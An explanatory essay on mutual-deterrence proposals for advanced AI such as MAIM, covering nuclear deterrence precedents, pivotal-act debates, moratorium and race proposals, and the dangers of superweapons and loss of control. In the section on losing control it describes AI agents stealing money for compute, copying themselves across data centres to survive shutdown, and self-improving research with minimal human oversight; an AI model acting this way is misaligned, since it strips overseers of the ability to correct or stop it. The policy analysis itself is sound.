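# What mutual-deterrence regimes for advanced AI are meant to prevent

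## What deterrence is and why it is proposed for AI

Mutual deterrence for advanced AI is a proposal for how great powers could live with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Each power would threaten to disable any rival project that makes a bid for dominance, and would expect the same treatment in return. The best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. Its name and much of its reasoning come from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

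Nuclear deterrence was meant to prevent a nuclear attack, but deterrence for AI could have several aims. A state might want to stop a rival from building superintelligence at all, from using it to dominate others, or from building it so hastily that nobody can control the result. A threat that prevents one of these may not prevent the others, and a rival cannot heed a threat unless it knows which act will trigger it.

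### How a deterrent threat works

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2021 volume on deterrence, Lawrence Freedman writes that A deters B when A persuades B not to take a specified step by convincing B that the likely costs exceed the expected gains. This depends on how B interprets the threat, whatever A intended, and B may not believe it. Deterrence can also fail because A does not notice what B is doing until B has done it. Success is hard to confirm because when nothing happens, the threat may have worked, or B may never have planned to act.

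The "specified step", or red line, is the act that the deterring state says will trigger its response. In Cold War Europe it was an attack on a member of NATO, the American-led alliance. An advantage of that line was that everyone could tell whether they had crossed it.

A state can make crossing a red line unattractive in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. For example, NATO could station enough tanks and troops in Europe to stop a Soviet invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act, such as nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union in response to an invasion that might otherwise have succeeded. A threat of punishment can look more frightening but be less believable. As Freedman points out, an American president who carried out the nuclear threat on Europe's behalf would have put American cities at risk, and the allies wondered whether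 any president would do so. Threatening to sabotage an AI project is mostly deterrence by denial, because the aim is to make the project fail, while threatening a rival's other assets would be deterrence by punishment.

A preemptive attack answers an enemy attack that is about to happen, while a preventive attack aims to deny the enemy an advantage it might gain later. *Striking First*, a 2006 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, treats Israel's decision to open the 1967 war as a rare case where attacking first was a relatively easy choice, because the threat looked nearly certain and the benefit of going first was large. Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, was preventive because Iraq had no nuclear bomb at the time.

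The distinction between preemptive and preventive attacks matters in law. Under the traditional standard, a state may strike first in self-defence only if it knows with certainty or near certainty that an attack is imminent. That rules out preventive attacks, although some legal scholars have proposed an exception for a state that is about to lose its last chance to forestall a threat. The two kinds of attack also require different intelligence. Spies look for signs that the enemy is preparing to act before a preemptive attack, but for a preventive one they have to predict what the enemy will be able to do, and will want to do, years later. An attack on an unfinished AI system would ordinarily count as preventive.

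### Mutual assured destruction

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is a situation in which any nuclear exchange would be catastrophic for both sides, whoever fires first. It requires more than both sides having nuclear weapons. Freedman recounts that in the mid-1950s, RAND analysts showed that a well-designed surprise attack on the other side's nuclear forces might leave that side unable to retaliate. If so, each side has a reason to strike first, and a further reason if it suspects the other side has noticed the same thing. The solution was a secure second strike, the ability to absorb such an attack and still retaliate. Missile submarines contributed most to this ability because they are very hard to find.

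In a 1967 speech known as "Mutual Deterrence", US defence secretary Robert McNamara said that the American forces kept on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, averaging over a megaton each. He said that 400 of them delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. By those figures, a surprise attack would have had to destroy more than four-fifths of the alert weapons to prevent retaliation on that scale, assuming none of the surviving weapons failed on the way. McNamara saw no foreseeable danger that the Soviets could do this.

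Missile defences can therefore add to the temptation to strike first. Suppose a first strike leaves the victim with 600 weapons, and the attacker's defences can stop half of them. Only 300 arrive, fewer than McNamara's 400. Defences that would be hopeless against a full attack might still be good enough against the weapons left after a surprise one. Most Cold War analysts accepted some version of this argument, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions*. A minority thought defences would increase stability by weakening the first strike itself.

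McNamara also objected that missile defences would lead to an arms race. In a draft memorandum to President Johnson, he argued that Moscow would respond to an American system by adding offensive weapons, leaving the United States no less likely to be attacked and no better protected if it was. In June 1967 he made the case against missile defences over a summit lunch with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) describes as "bemused".

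Five years later the two governments nonetheless wrote the idea into law with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972, in which each agreed not to deploy a missile defence of its national territory. The treaty text (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1972) allowed each country two small exceptions, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Each side verified compliance with its own satellites and other "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other's or hide things from them. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* explains that without effective national defences, each side stayed exposed to a retaliatory strike that would assure its own destruction, and so had reason not to attack first. The treaty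 lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002, after President George W. Bush argued that it hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue states".

The treaty is an attractive model for the AI proposals because two hostile powers chose to remain vulnerable and set out in writing how they would do so. MAD deterred both sides from using their nuclear weapons, but it did not stop them from building thousands or improving them. Preventing a rival from getting the weapon at all is a different aim, and it has its own precedents.

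### Striking a rival's programme early

Hendrycks and colleagues mention two of these from the early nuclear age. One is Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and usually a pacifist, who by their account proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. After 1945 the United States alone had the bomb, and in the Baruch Plan it offered to put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviets refused. In the letter *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, Russell (1948) recalled making a narrower proposal, that the countries favouring such control should band together and tell the Soviets they would face war if they did not join the scheme and let inspectors in.

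That is a conditional threat, and scholars have disagreed about how much the condition matters. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes calling for an outright attack, which Russell never did, from calling for an attack if the Soviets refused terms. Perkins also asks whether Russell expected a refusal. From 1945 to 1947, Russell said publicly that the Soviets would probably give way. By the time of the 1948 letter he no longer expected them to, but still thought war was worth it. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, rejects the label of preventive war, arguing that Russell wanted the threat to avoid a war. Russell himself accepted the label. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war against communism, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (reprinted in The Spectator,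 1996).

Perkins's distinction seems right as history, and it matters morally whether someone expects the threat to be enough. But the two positions no longer differ once the other side refuses. Russell recognized this, saying in the same interview, as Perkins quotes it, that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". His scheme also assumed that only one side had the bomb, which stopped being true when the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

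The second case got as far as government planning. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified papers to reconstruct how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations dealt with China's nuclear programme between 1960 and 1964. President Kennedy regarded a Chinese bomb as close to intolerable. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to coerce Beijing into signing a nuclear test ban. The options ranged from propaganda, sabotage and blockade to conventional air attacks on the nuclear sites and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a "selected" target. But in the covering memorandum, General Curtis LeMay called overt force unrealistic because China might retaliate, the fighting might spread, and Washington would struggle to justify the attack abroad. He thought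 the prospects would be much better with Soviet cooperation.

The Kennedy administration sought Soviet help against China's nuclear programme. In May 1963 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, suggested private talks on the programme to the Soviet ambassador, who was not interested. Premier Khrushchev also rebuffed the Americans. Officials then considered acting without the Soviets, including a raid by commandos from Taiwan. Meanwhile Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, had been studying the likely effects of a Chinese bomb. He concluded in late 1963 that it would neither pose a major threat to American interests nor alter the balance of power in the region. By autumn 1964 President Johnson was facing an election and had no partner for a strike. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. Taiwan's president, Chiang Kai-shek, kept pressing for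 military action afterwards, without success, according to the National Security Archive (2001).

American intelligence had also misread the Chinese nuclear programme that the United States was considering destroying. Analysts expected a plutonium bomb, but the Chinese built theirs from enriched uranium. In 1963 US officials judged that the enrichment plant at Lanzhou had room for about 1,800 compressor stages, when weapons-grade uranium needed 4,000. The plant was only months from producing enough for a weapon. Analysts made these mistakes even though the targets were large industrial buildings and the US had carried out spy-plane flights and two dozen successful satellite missions over "denied areas". Burr and Richelson do not present the bad intelligence as the reason for holding back, and the politics would probably have been enough to prevent a strike. But a strike based on that intelligence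 could easily have hit the wrong targets or come too late.

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged the centrifuges used to enrich uranium in Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues use it as the model for covert sabotage of AI, in which hackers degrade a system's training so that the finished system performs poorly. Stuxnet is good evidence that an attacker can damage a closely guarded programme without bombing it. It is a weaker precedent for deterrence, because a threat has to be known in advance to discourage anyone, and covert sabotage works best when the owner blames faulty equipment.

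### Why an AI lead might frighten a rival

Governments considered these measures against bombs, whose effects nobody doubted. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a lead in AI could be as alarming. They make one argument for the case where the leader keeps control of what it builds and another for the case where it loses control.

If superintelligence were developed, it would speed up the invention of all kinds of weapons. The worst result for everyone else would be a strategic monopoly, in which one state could dominate all others, including nuclear-armed ones. An AI system that could locate every missile submarine and mobile launcher would remove the secure second strike on which MAD depends, and a working missile shield would do the same by stopping the retaliatory missiles. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the advantage might be less clear-cut, because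 AI would also improve decoys and concealment, and a decisive lead could be short-lived and hard to measure while it lasted. These are fair reasons to doubt that a monopoly would arrive when expected, but they may not reassure a rival government much, since it would still have to decide how to respond to a lead it could not measure.

In the second branch, the leader loses control of its AI system, meaning humans can no longer direct, correct or stop it. The harm would spread beyond the country responsible, so a rival has reason to fear the project's failure as well as its success.

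Fear of domination and fear of losing control could each lead a state to threaten sabotage, but different assurances would ease them. A government afraid of domination might accept a share in the technology, or firm limits on its military use. Such promises would do little to reassure a government afraid of losing control, because they concern the future behaviour of a system that the party making them may be unable to control. That government needs to prevent the system from being built, or at least from being built recklessly.

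## 2022 to 2024: one decisive act, an agreed halt, or a national race

Proposals to stop other people's AI projects by force predate MAIM. The early ones came from writers who worried much more about losing control of AI than about a foreign power using it to dominate. At first they imagined an AI company stopping these projects, and only later a government.

### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

The idea of one decisive act comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across all kinds of thinking, to kill everyone. In it, Yudkowsky argues that a project that somehow built a safe AGI would have to use it to carry out a "pivotal act", a single action that stops anyone else from building an unaligned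 AGI that destroys the world. An unaligned system is one whose goals differ from what its makers intended. Alignment researchers had used "pivotal act" more broadly, for any event that drastically improves humanity's chances, but here it refers only to preventing an unaligned AGI from destroying the world.

Yudkowsky thought one item was enough because he believed that an unaligned AI above some dangerous level of ability would kill everybody, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake and try again. He also expected the number of groups able to build such an AI to keep growing, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He guessed that two years after the leading group became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If the leader held back, or built only something harmless and too weak to stop them, those five could still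 destroy it. He thought that even an agreement among all the powerful groups would only delay the problem until weaker ones caught up, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

On these premises, a careful project succeeds only once it has stopped everyone else. Other goals matter far less. Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that completed some pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

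His usual example of a pivotal act is using tiny machines to hunt down and "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors used to train AI. He said he did not advocate this. It was a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act would take, and he chose it partly because he thought every real option was too far outside respectable opinion to discuss.

The example also shows why he was pessimistic. An AI that could destroy the world's GPUs could do many other things, so nobody could rely on its weakness to keep it safe. Its makers could not practise the act beforehand, since people would notice a failed attempt. They could not check the plan either, because the AI would only be useful if it could find a plan that humans could not have found or fully understood. Yudkowsky concluded that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning an act that would stop everybody else but that an AI weak enough to be safe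 could carry out. The pivotal act is therefore better read as his measure of how hard the problem is than as a plan he expected anyone to carry out.

The definition also doesn't restrict what the winning project does next or who controls it. A project that could destroy its rivals' chips in every country would be close to having the strategic monopoly that worries Hendrycks and colleagues, even if its owners wanted only to prevent extinction. A foreign government would have no good way to tell whether that was all they wanted.

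Yudkowsky also did not expect a balance of power among several superintelligences to keep humanity safe. He thought that even twenty of them with different goals would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. If he is right, mutual deterrence has to work before anyone builds a superintelligence, because it can only preserve a balance between human governments.

### Critch's objection

The idea was already circulating before *AGI Ruin* appeared in June 2022. In April 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published one of the main criticisms of it, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He reports having met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first lab to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down all the others. The methods he describes include hacking competitors and destroying their data, sending small robots to wreck their hardware, running mass media campaigns to have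 them legally shut down, and threatening them until they close.

Most of Critch's argument concerns the harm the plan would do before anyone carried it out. An institution with such a plan needs staff who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Outsiders would not want to work with them, and as the team grew, its members would come to distrust each other too. If they obtained a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could shut them down or prepare a defence. Other labs would hear of the plan, if only through departing staff. They would then have reason to race and even to fear for their physical safety, and that fear would lead them to take more risks.

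Critch accepts much of the reasoning behind the pivotal act. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if one group builds it safely while the world lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he doesn't think this means the first group has to stop the others itself. Long before it has AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

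Critch argues that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The emergencies include an AGI that has leaked onto the internet and "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely". But Critch objects to AI companies being the ones who prepare for this.

Yudkowsky replied that getting humanity to do this sounded impossible, and suggested that Critch start with the much simpler task of banning experiments that make viruses more dangerous. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* likewise said that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and thought supporters of pivotal acts were driven more by despair about global institutions than by bad reasoning. Critch then proposed reaching the same result through many smaller steps by different states and companies, such as a worldwide network of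 pulse devices that would shut down equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would operate the network, and what violence they would use against countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how scary these things are, and that Critch's version sounded less scary mainly because it was vague.

That seems a fair criticism of the network, but it does not rebut what Critch said about fear and racing. The defence of pivotal acts depends on the alternatives being hopeless, which is a judgement about politics more than about AI. If governments can be persuaded to act, a company's secret plan to attack its competitors looks dangerous and unnecessary. But handing the job to governments does not remove the fear, because a state that expects a rival to attack its data centres has much the same reasons to hurry and hide as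 one of Critch's labs.

### A moratorium backed by airstrikes

Within a year of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky was proposing that governments stop AI development. In March 2023 an open letter called on labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little, and TIME (2023) published his alternative, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*.

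He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down all large GPU clusters and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, and lower the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. He would have liked to exempt systems trained only for problems in biology, but was ready to drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all.

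Countries in the agreement would enforce it against countries outside it. If intelligence showed that one of those countries was building a GPU cluster, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should also say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that they would accept some risk of such an exchange.

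Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. In a note two days later, Yudkowsky denied it and said he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He meant that the allies should bomb the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation.

The same note contains a fairly complete theory of deterrence. Suppose Britain, the United States and China believe that a large training run could kill everyone, and Russia starts building the data centre for one. Russia might expect a nuclear threat to make the three countries back down, when they are frightened enough to strike anyway. Yudkowsky thought they must therefore announce well in advance what they believe and what they will do. He added that this holds even if they are wrong about the danger, because Russia still needs to be able to predict their response.

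Two years before MAIM, Yudkowsky's proposal already had a red line, a threatened response and a reason to publish both. He drew the line at chips and computing power, which outsiders might be able to count. This choice fits his worry, in the same article, that the thresholds that matter may not be obvious, so a lab could cross one without noticing.

The threat would come from states that had already agreed to stop their own work, unlike the threat in MAIM. Yudkowsky allowed no military exemption because he thought China needed to see that the United States was trying to prevent a disaster, not to gain an advantage. If such a moratorium held, it would address the fears of both domination and loss of control, since nobody would have a superintelligence. It would not restrict what people could do with AI trained below the cap.

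One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* was alarmed that a prominent figure wanted governments to commit in advance to strikes, including on nuclear powers. Yudkowsky replied that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, that lawful force differs from ordinary violence, and that honest advocates should state the consequences of what they propose. He conceded that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to threaten to strike a non-signatory. He cited Israel's raid on Osirak as a precedent.

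Osirak is a weak precedent for bombing a nuclear-armed country, because Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the allies being willing to bomb such a country. He did not expect governments to adopt his proposal, but presented it as what survival would take.

### A Narrow Path

Others tried to turn the call for a halt into something closer to legislation. In October 2023, Miotti and Wasil (2023) argued in *Taking control* that voluntary commitments from AI companies were not enough. They proposed a global cap on the computing power used in training, a multinational consortium to put advanced AI under democratic oversight, and a requirement that developers show that a dangerous experiment is acceptably safe before running it.

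Andrea Miotti directs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against extinction risk from AI, and a year later it published a longer plan. *A Narrow Path* (2024) aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years through a response that is "coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed", which rules out a pivotal act by a single company. In the first of its three phases, countries would immediately pass laws and set up regulators. The prohibitions belong to this phase, and they cover:

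- superintelligence itself;
- AI systems that improve other AI systems;
- AI systems capable of breaking out of the computing environment in which their operators run them;
- "unbounded" AI systems, whose capabilities nobody can reliably limit or predict in advance;
- AI systems with enough general intelligence to reach a superhuman level at general tasks.

Developers would also need licences for the more capable systems, and would have to justify a system's safety before deploying it.

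The list is longer than Yudkowsky's, but it is meant to prevent the same catastrophe. A law that banned only superintelligence would give a regulator little to enforce until somebody had nearly built it. The other prohibitions are meant to catch a project earlier, by banning the routes to superintelligence and the abilities that would make a system hard to contain. The ban on AI improving AI is especially important because that process could let a project pull ahead faster than regulators or rivals could react.

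In the second phase, international institutions would keep these measures from collapsing because of rivalry between states, or because a government or private group went ahead regardless. The third phase would then develop the science needed to build transformative AI under human control, including a "metrology", or science of measurement, for intelligence. *A Narrow Path* therefore proposes a long delay but allows narrow AI throughout.

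The order of the phases is awkward because a limit on general intelligence has to apply from the start, but the science needed to measure it comes last. Early regulators would therefore have to use rougher stand-ins such as computing power. The plan also calls for national regulators with adequate independence from political decisions, which is hard to imagine in China. These difficulties make it harder for a rival government to trust that everyone is observing the prohibitions, though they don't show that the prohibitions are wrong. Later proposals for such bans include *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose first article forbids developing superintelligence by any means.

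### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In the month after ControlAI published its plan, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended nearly the opposite. The Commission reports to Congress on how trade and economic relations with China affect national security. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

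The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also asked Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", the highest priority in the system that puts urgent defence orders ahead of other customers' orders.

The Commission's goal was ambitious even by the standards of the field. It defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second part of that definition goes well beyond the first and comes close to describing the superintelligence that *A Narrow Path* would ban.

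In her *Opening Statement* (2024), the Commission's chairman, Robin Cleveland, said that the commissioners had approved the annual report unanimously. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. The atomic bomb is an obvious example, though the American monopoly on it was brief.

The Commission did not say in its recommendation what the programme was meant to prevent, but its stated goal of American "AGI leadership" suggests the concern was that China might reach AGI first. Other items on the list, including a task force to limit China's access to advanced technologies and a new office to restrict American investment there, suggest the same concern. The AGI recommendation does not mention losing control of the system, and it sets no limit on what the United States would do with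 it. Yudkowsky's moratorium was the reverse on those points and did not depend on who was ahead.

The case for a race also needed evidence that China was racing to build AGI. The Commission's report described the two countries as "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology, according to *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder. That is a reason to worry about competition in general, but it does not show that Beijing had a crash programme to build AGI. An American programme might well give Beijing a reason to start one.

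Even if Congress never acted on the recommendation, Chinese planners could reasonably treat an American bid for dominance as a real possibility, because an official American body had openly proposed a state effort to reach AGI before China. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, appeared less than four months later. It rejected a moratorium as too hard to verify and argued that a Manhattan Project would fail because China would notice it and act before it was finished.

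## March 2025: the dangers MAIM is meant to prevent

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, sorts the dangers of advanced AI into competition between states, terrorism, and loss of control. It proposes three tools: deterrence, in the form of MAIM; nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI capabilities, chips and model files away from terrorists and rogue states; and competitiveness, which means keeping a country strong as its economy and armed forces come to depend on AI. MAIM is meant to address some of the danger from rival states and some of the danger of losing control, but none of the danger from terrorists.

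### Rival states

One danger from rival states is economic. Until now a country's power has rested largely on its wealth and population. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to do much of the work that people do now. A country could then turn money into labour by buying chips, and countries with few chips would fall behind. In a podcast interview for the legal site Lawfare, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that more than 90% of the value added in the AI chip supply chain comes from the West and its allies. But the chain ends in Taiwan, so a Chinese invasion or blockade would wipe out the main American advantage.

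The other danger is a superweapon, a weapon so advanced that it gives one side a sweeping military advantage. Some superweapons would leave the victim's nuclear forces intact, a result Hendrycks and colleagues call "subnuclear dominance". Their examples are a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic pulse devices, and a new generation of drones. A country with these weapons might win almost any conventional war, but it would still have to worry about provoking a nuclear one. According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure with nuclear weapons.

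A commentary from LawAI, a research group on law and AI, says the key condition for a strategic monopoly is that one nuclear power's AI disables another's arsenal, so that the first can threaten a nuclear strike without fear of reprisal. As possible means, Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that finds submarines, missile shields, a "fog of war" machine that would hide an attacker's intentions through elaborate deceptions, and weapons that nobody has yet imagined. They compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

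In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a commentary on the paper, Hendrycks (2025) concedes that a strategic monopoly probably requires undermining mutual assured destruction, which he calls "a high bar". The bar is high because even if an AI system located nine of a rival's ten submarines, the remaining one could still destroy the attacker's largest cities.

A superintelligence could work on all kinds of weapons at once, and one success might be enough, so his argument does not depend on any particular superweapon being likely. In the Lawfare interview, he said that anyone who expects superintelligence not to upset the nuclear balance is betting that technology has few big breakthroughs left, and he did not think governments would take that bet.

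Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, is more willing to take it. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive much sooner in some fields than in others. Even where AI helps a great deal, scientists still have to validate its discoveries and factories have to make the products, which takes years. He thinks no single moment will give one country the chance to dominate all the others. But he accepts that perceptions matter as much as reality, and that a government that expects a sudden shift might act on that belief.

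Mazarr's best reason seems to be the delay between a design and a working weapon, at least for a missile shield or a network of ocean sensors, which have to be built. It applies much less to a cyberweapon, which needs no factory. If Mazarr is right about the rest, subnuclear dominance could still come quickly, while a strategic monopoly would come slowly enough for rivals to see it and respond. They might not respond calmly, because a government that can see a shield being built also knows how long it has left to attack.

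### Terrorists

The second heading concerns people who could do far more harm with AI than without it. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. An AI with an expert's knowledge of virology could guide such a group through making a biological weapon. Because pathogens copy themselves, a small release could grow into a pandemic. AI could also help a group without skilled hackers attack power grids and water systems.

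*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that biological attacks and cyberattacks on infrastructure both favour the attacker. Even if AI speeds up the search for a vaccine or a cure, people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it while the disease spreads. Infrastructure often runs on old equipment that its operators cannot easily patch or switch off. If this is right, giving everyone the same powerful AI will not remove the attacker's advantage, because defenders will be too slow to use theirs.

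The claim is easier to accept for biology than for computing. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* expects AI to improve computer security too, so that new kinds of attack soon stop working. That may well be true of a modern data centre, whose owner can update its software within days. A water plant with controllers from the 1990s is harder to update, and it is the sort of target Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind.

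Deterrence does little to stop terrorists from misusing AI. States can't sabotage a terrorist group's AI project if the group is only using a model that someone else trained, and a group willing to die may not care about punishment. Hendrycks writes in his commentary that powerful countries can deter one another, but "nonstate actors cannot be subject to robust deterrence".

Hendrycks also doubts that great powers would want to sabotage one another over biological weapons. When Kevin Frazier suggested in the interview that an AI able to create such weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM, Hendrycks replied that they are a poor man's atom bomb and offer little to a superpower that already has nuclear weapons. He said superpowers share an interest in keeping biological weapons from everyone else. Frazier then asked whether China might let some dangerous AI reach militants in the Middle East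 to draw the United States into a war there. Hendrycks thought this would be imprudent, because a model's advanced abilities tend to come together and China could not easily hand over only some of them.

He was more willing to include cyberattacks, saying that some forms of AI hacking might give a state reason to sabotage a rival. A program that could wreck a national power grid is a superweapon when a great power has it and a terrorist weapon when a small group does. A threat of retaliation might restrain the great power, but the small group has to be kept from obtaining the program.

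### Three ways to lose control

Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways of losing control of AI, which differ in how many people have to make a mistake. One of them, erosion of control, would be gradual, and nobody would have to intend it. A company whose managers check every decision an AI makes will lose business to one whose managers don't, and governments and armies feel similar pressure. People have a sensible reason for handing over each decision. After enough of these steps, society cannot manage without the systems, and nobody understands them well enough to take the decisions back.

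A single reckless or malicious person could unleash an AI agent. In 2023 somebody set up ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity, but it failed because it lacked the necessary skills. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a more capable agent to behave somewhat like a rogue state. North Korea has stolen billions of dollars through hacking, and an agent could do the same to pay for its own computing power. It could also copy itself between data centres so that shutting down one of them would not stop it.

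An intelligence recursion is fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish it from AI-assisted research, where AI speeds up the work of human researchers. To show why a recursion worries them, they imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. If its owner ran 10,000 copies, they would do the work of a million human researchers, and more because they would run around the clock.

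*Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that AI development would speed up only tenfold overall, which would still fit a decade of development into a year. This is cautious compared with the increase in labour. Hendrycks guessed in the Lawfare interview that OpenAI had about 200 researchers, and a million AI copies would be 5,000 times as many. A tenfold speedup therefore allows for most of the effort to be wasted, for example because the copies duplicate one another's work or wait for chips to run their experiments. The figure is more an illustration than a forecast, and even ten times could be too high if progress depends mainly on computing power and very little on ideas.

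The example shows how a small lead could become a large one. Suppose two countries are level and only one starts a recursion. A year later, it has made ten years of progress at the old pace while its rival has made one, so it is nine years ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja use this kind of reasoning to answer two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who had questioned whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when the two were probably only months apart. The reply works if the speedup lasts and the rival neither starts its own recursion nor steals the results.

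Speed also makes AI development harder to control. At ten times the old pace, the systems will make what used to be ten months of progress during a month-long safety review. The reviewers could use AI to keep up, but then they would have to trust that AI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect minimal human oversight during a recursion, with the systems having broad freedom in designing their successors. In the interview, Hendrycks said that the three most cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think people might lose control of such a process.

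A recursion could therefore lead to either outcome a rival fears, domination or loss of control. Hendrycks and Khoja name it as a specific activity to deter.

### Compton's threshold

A government might understand the risk of a recursion and start one anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists wondered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, reportedly would not go ahead if the chance was above three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders racing for superintelligence might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control, which would be more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

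The story about Compton is less solid than the comparison implies. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives her figure as three in a million. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times stricter. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and said, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

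Compton discussed the danger with Robert Oppenheimer while the Americans still feared that Germany would get the bomb first. The discussion took place in July 1943 according to Nautilus, or in the summer of 1942 according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Hendrycks and colleagues instead place the episode after Germany's defeat, when there was less reason to hurry. Buck also quotes Compton as saying it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If he did set his limit in 1942 or 1943, he was demanding near certainty in the middle of a race, which is some evidence that competition doesn't always make people reckless.

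He could also hope for an answer from physics. Wiescher and Langanke describe a 1946 report which found that the air would always lose energy faster than fusion could produce it, and experiments in the 1950s showed that fusion was even less likely than the report had assumed. Nobody has comparable equations for an intelligence recursion. In the Lawfare interview, Hendrycks put the chance of AI ending in catastrophe at about 50%, down from 80% some years before. When estimates can differ this much, a leader who wants to go ahead will have little trouble finding an adviser who gives a lower one.

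### Which tool is for which danger

Near the end of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues match the dangers to their three tools in a chart, which is the clearest statement of what they want MAIM to prevent.

| Danger | Main tool |
|---|---|
| Superweapons in the hands of a rival state | Deterrence |
| Losing control of an intelligence recursion | Deterrence |
| Terrorism | Nonproliferation |
| Unleashed AI agents | Nonproliferation |
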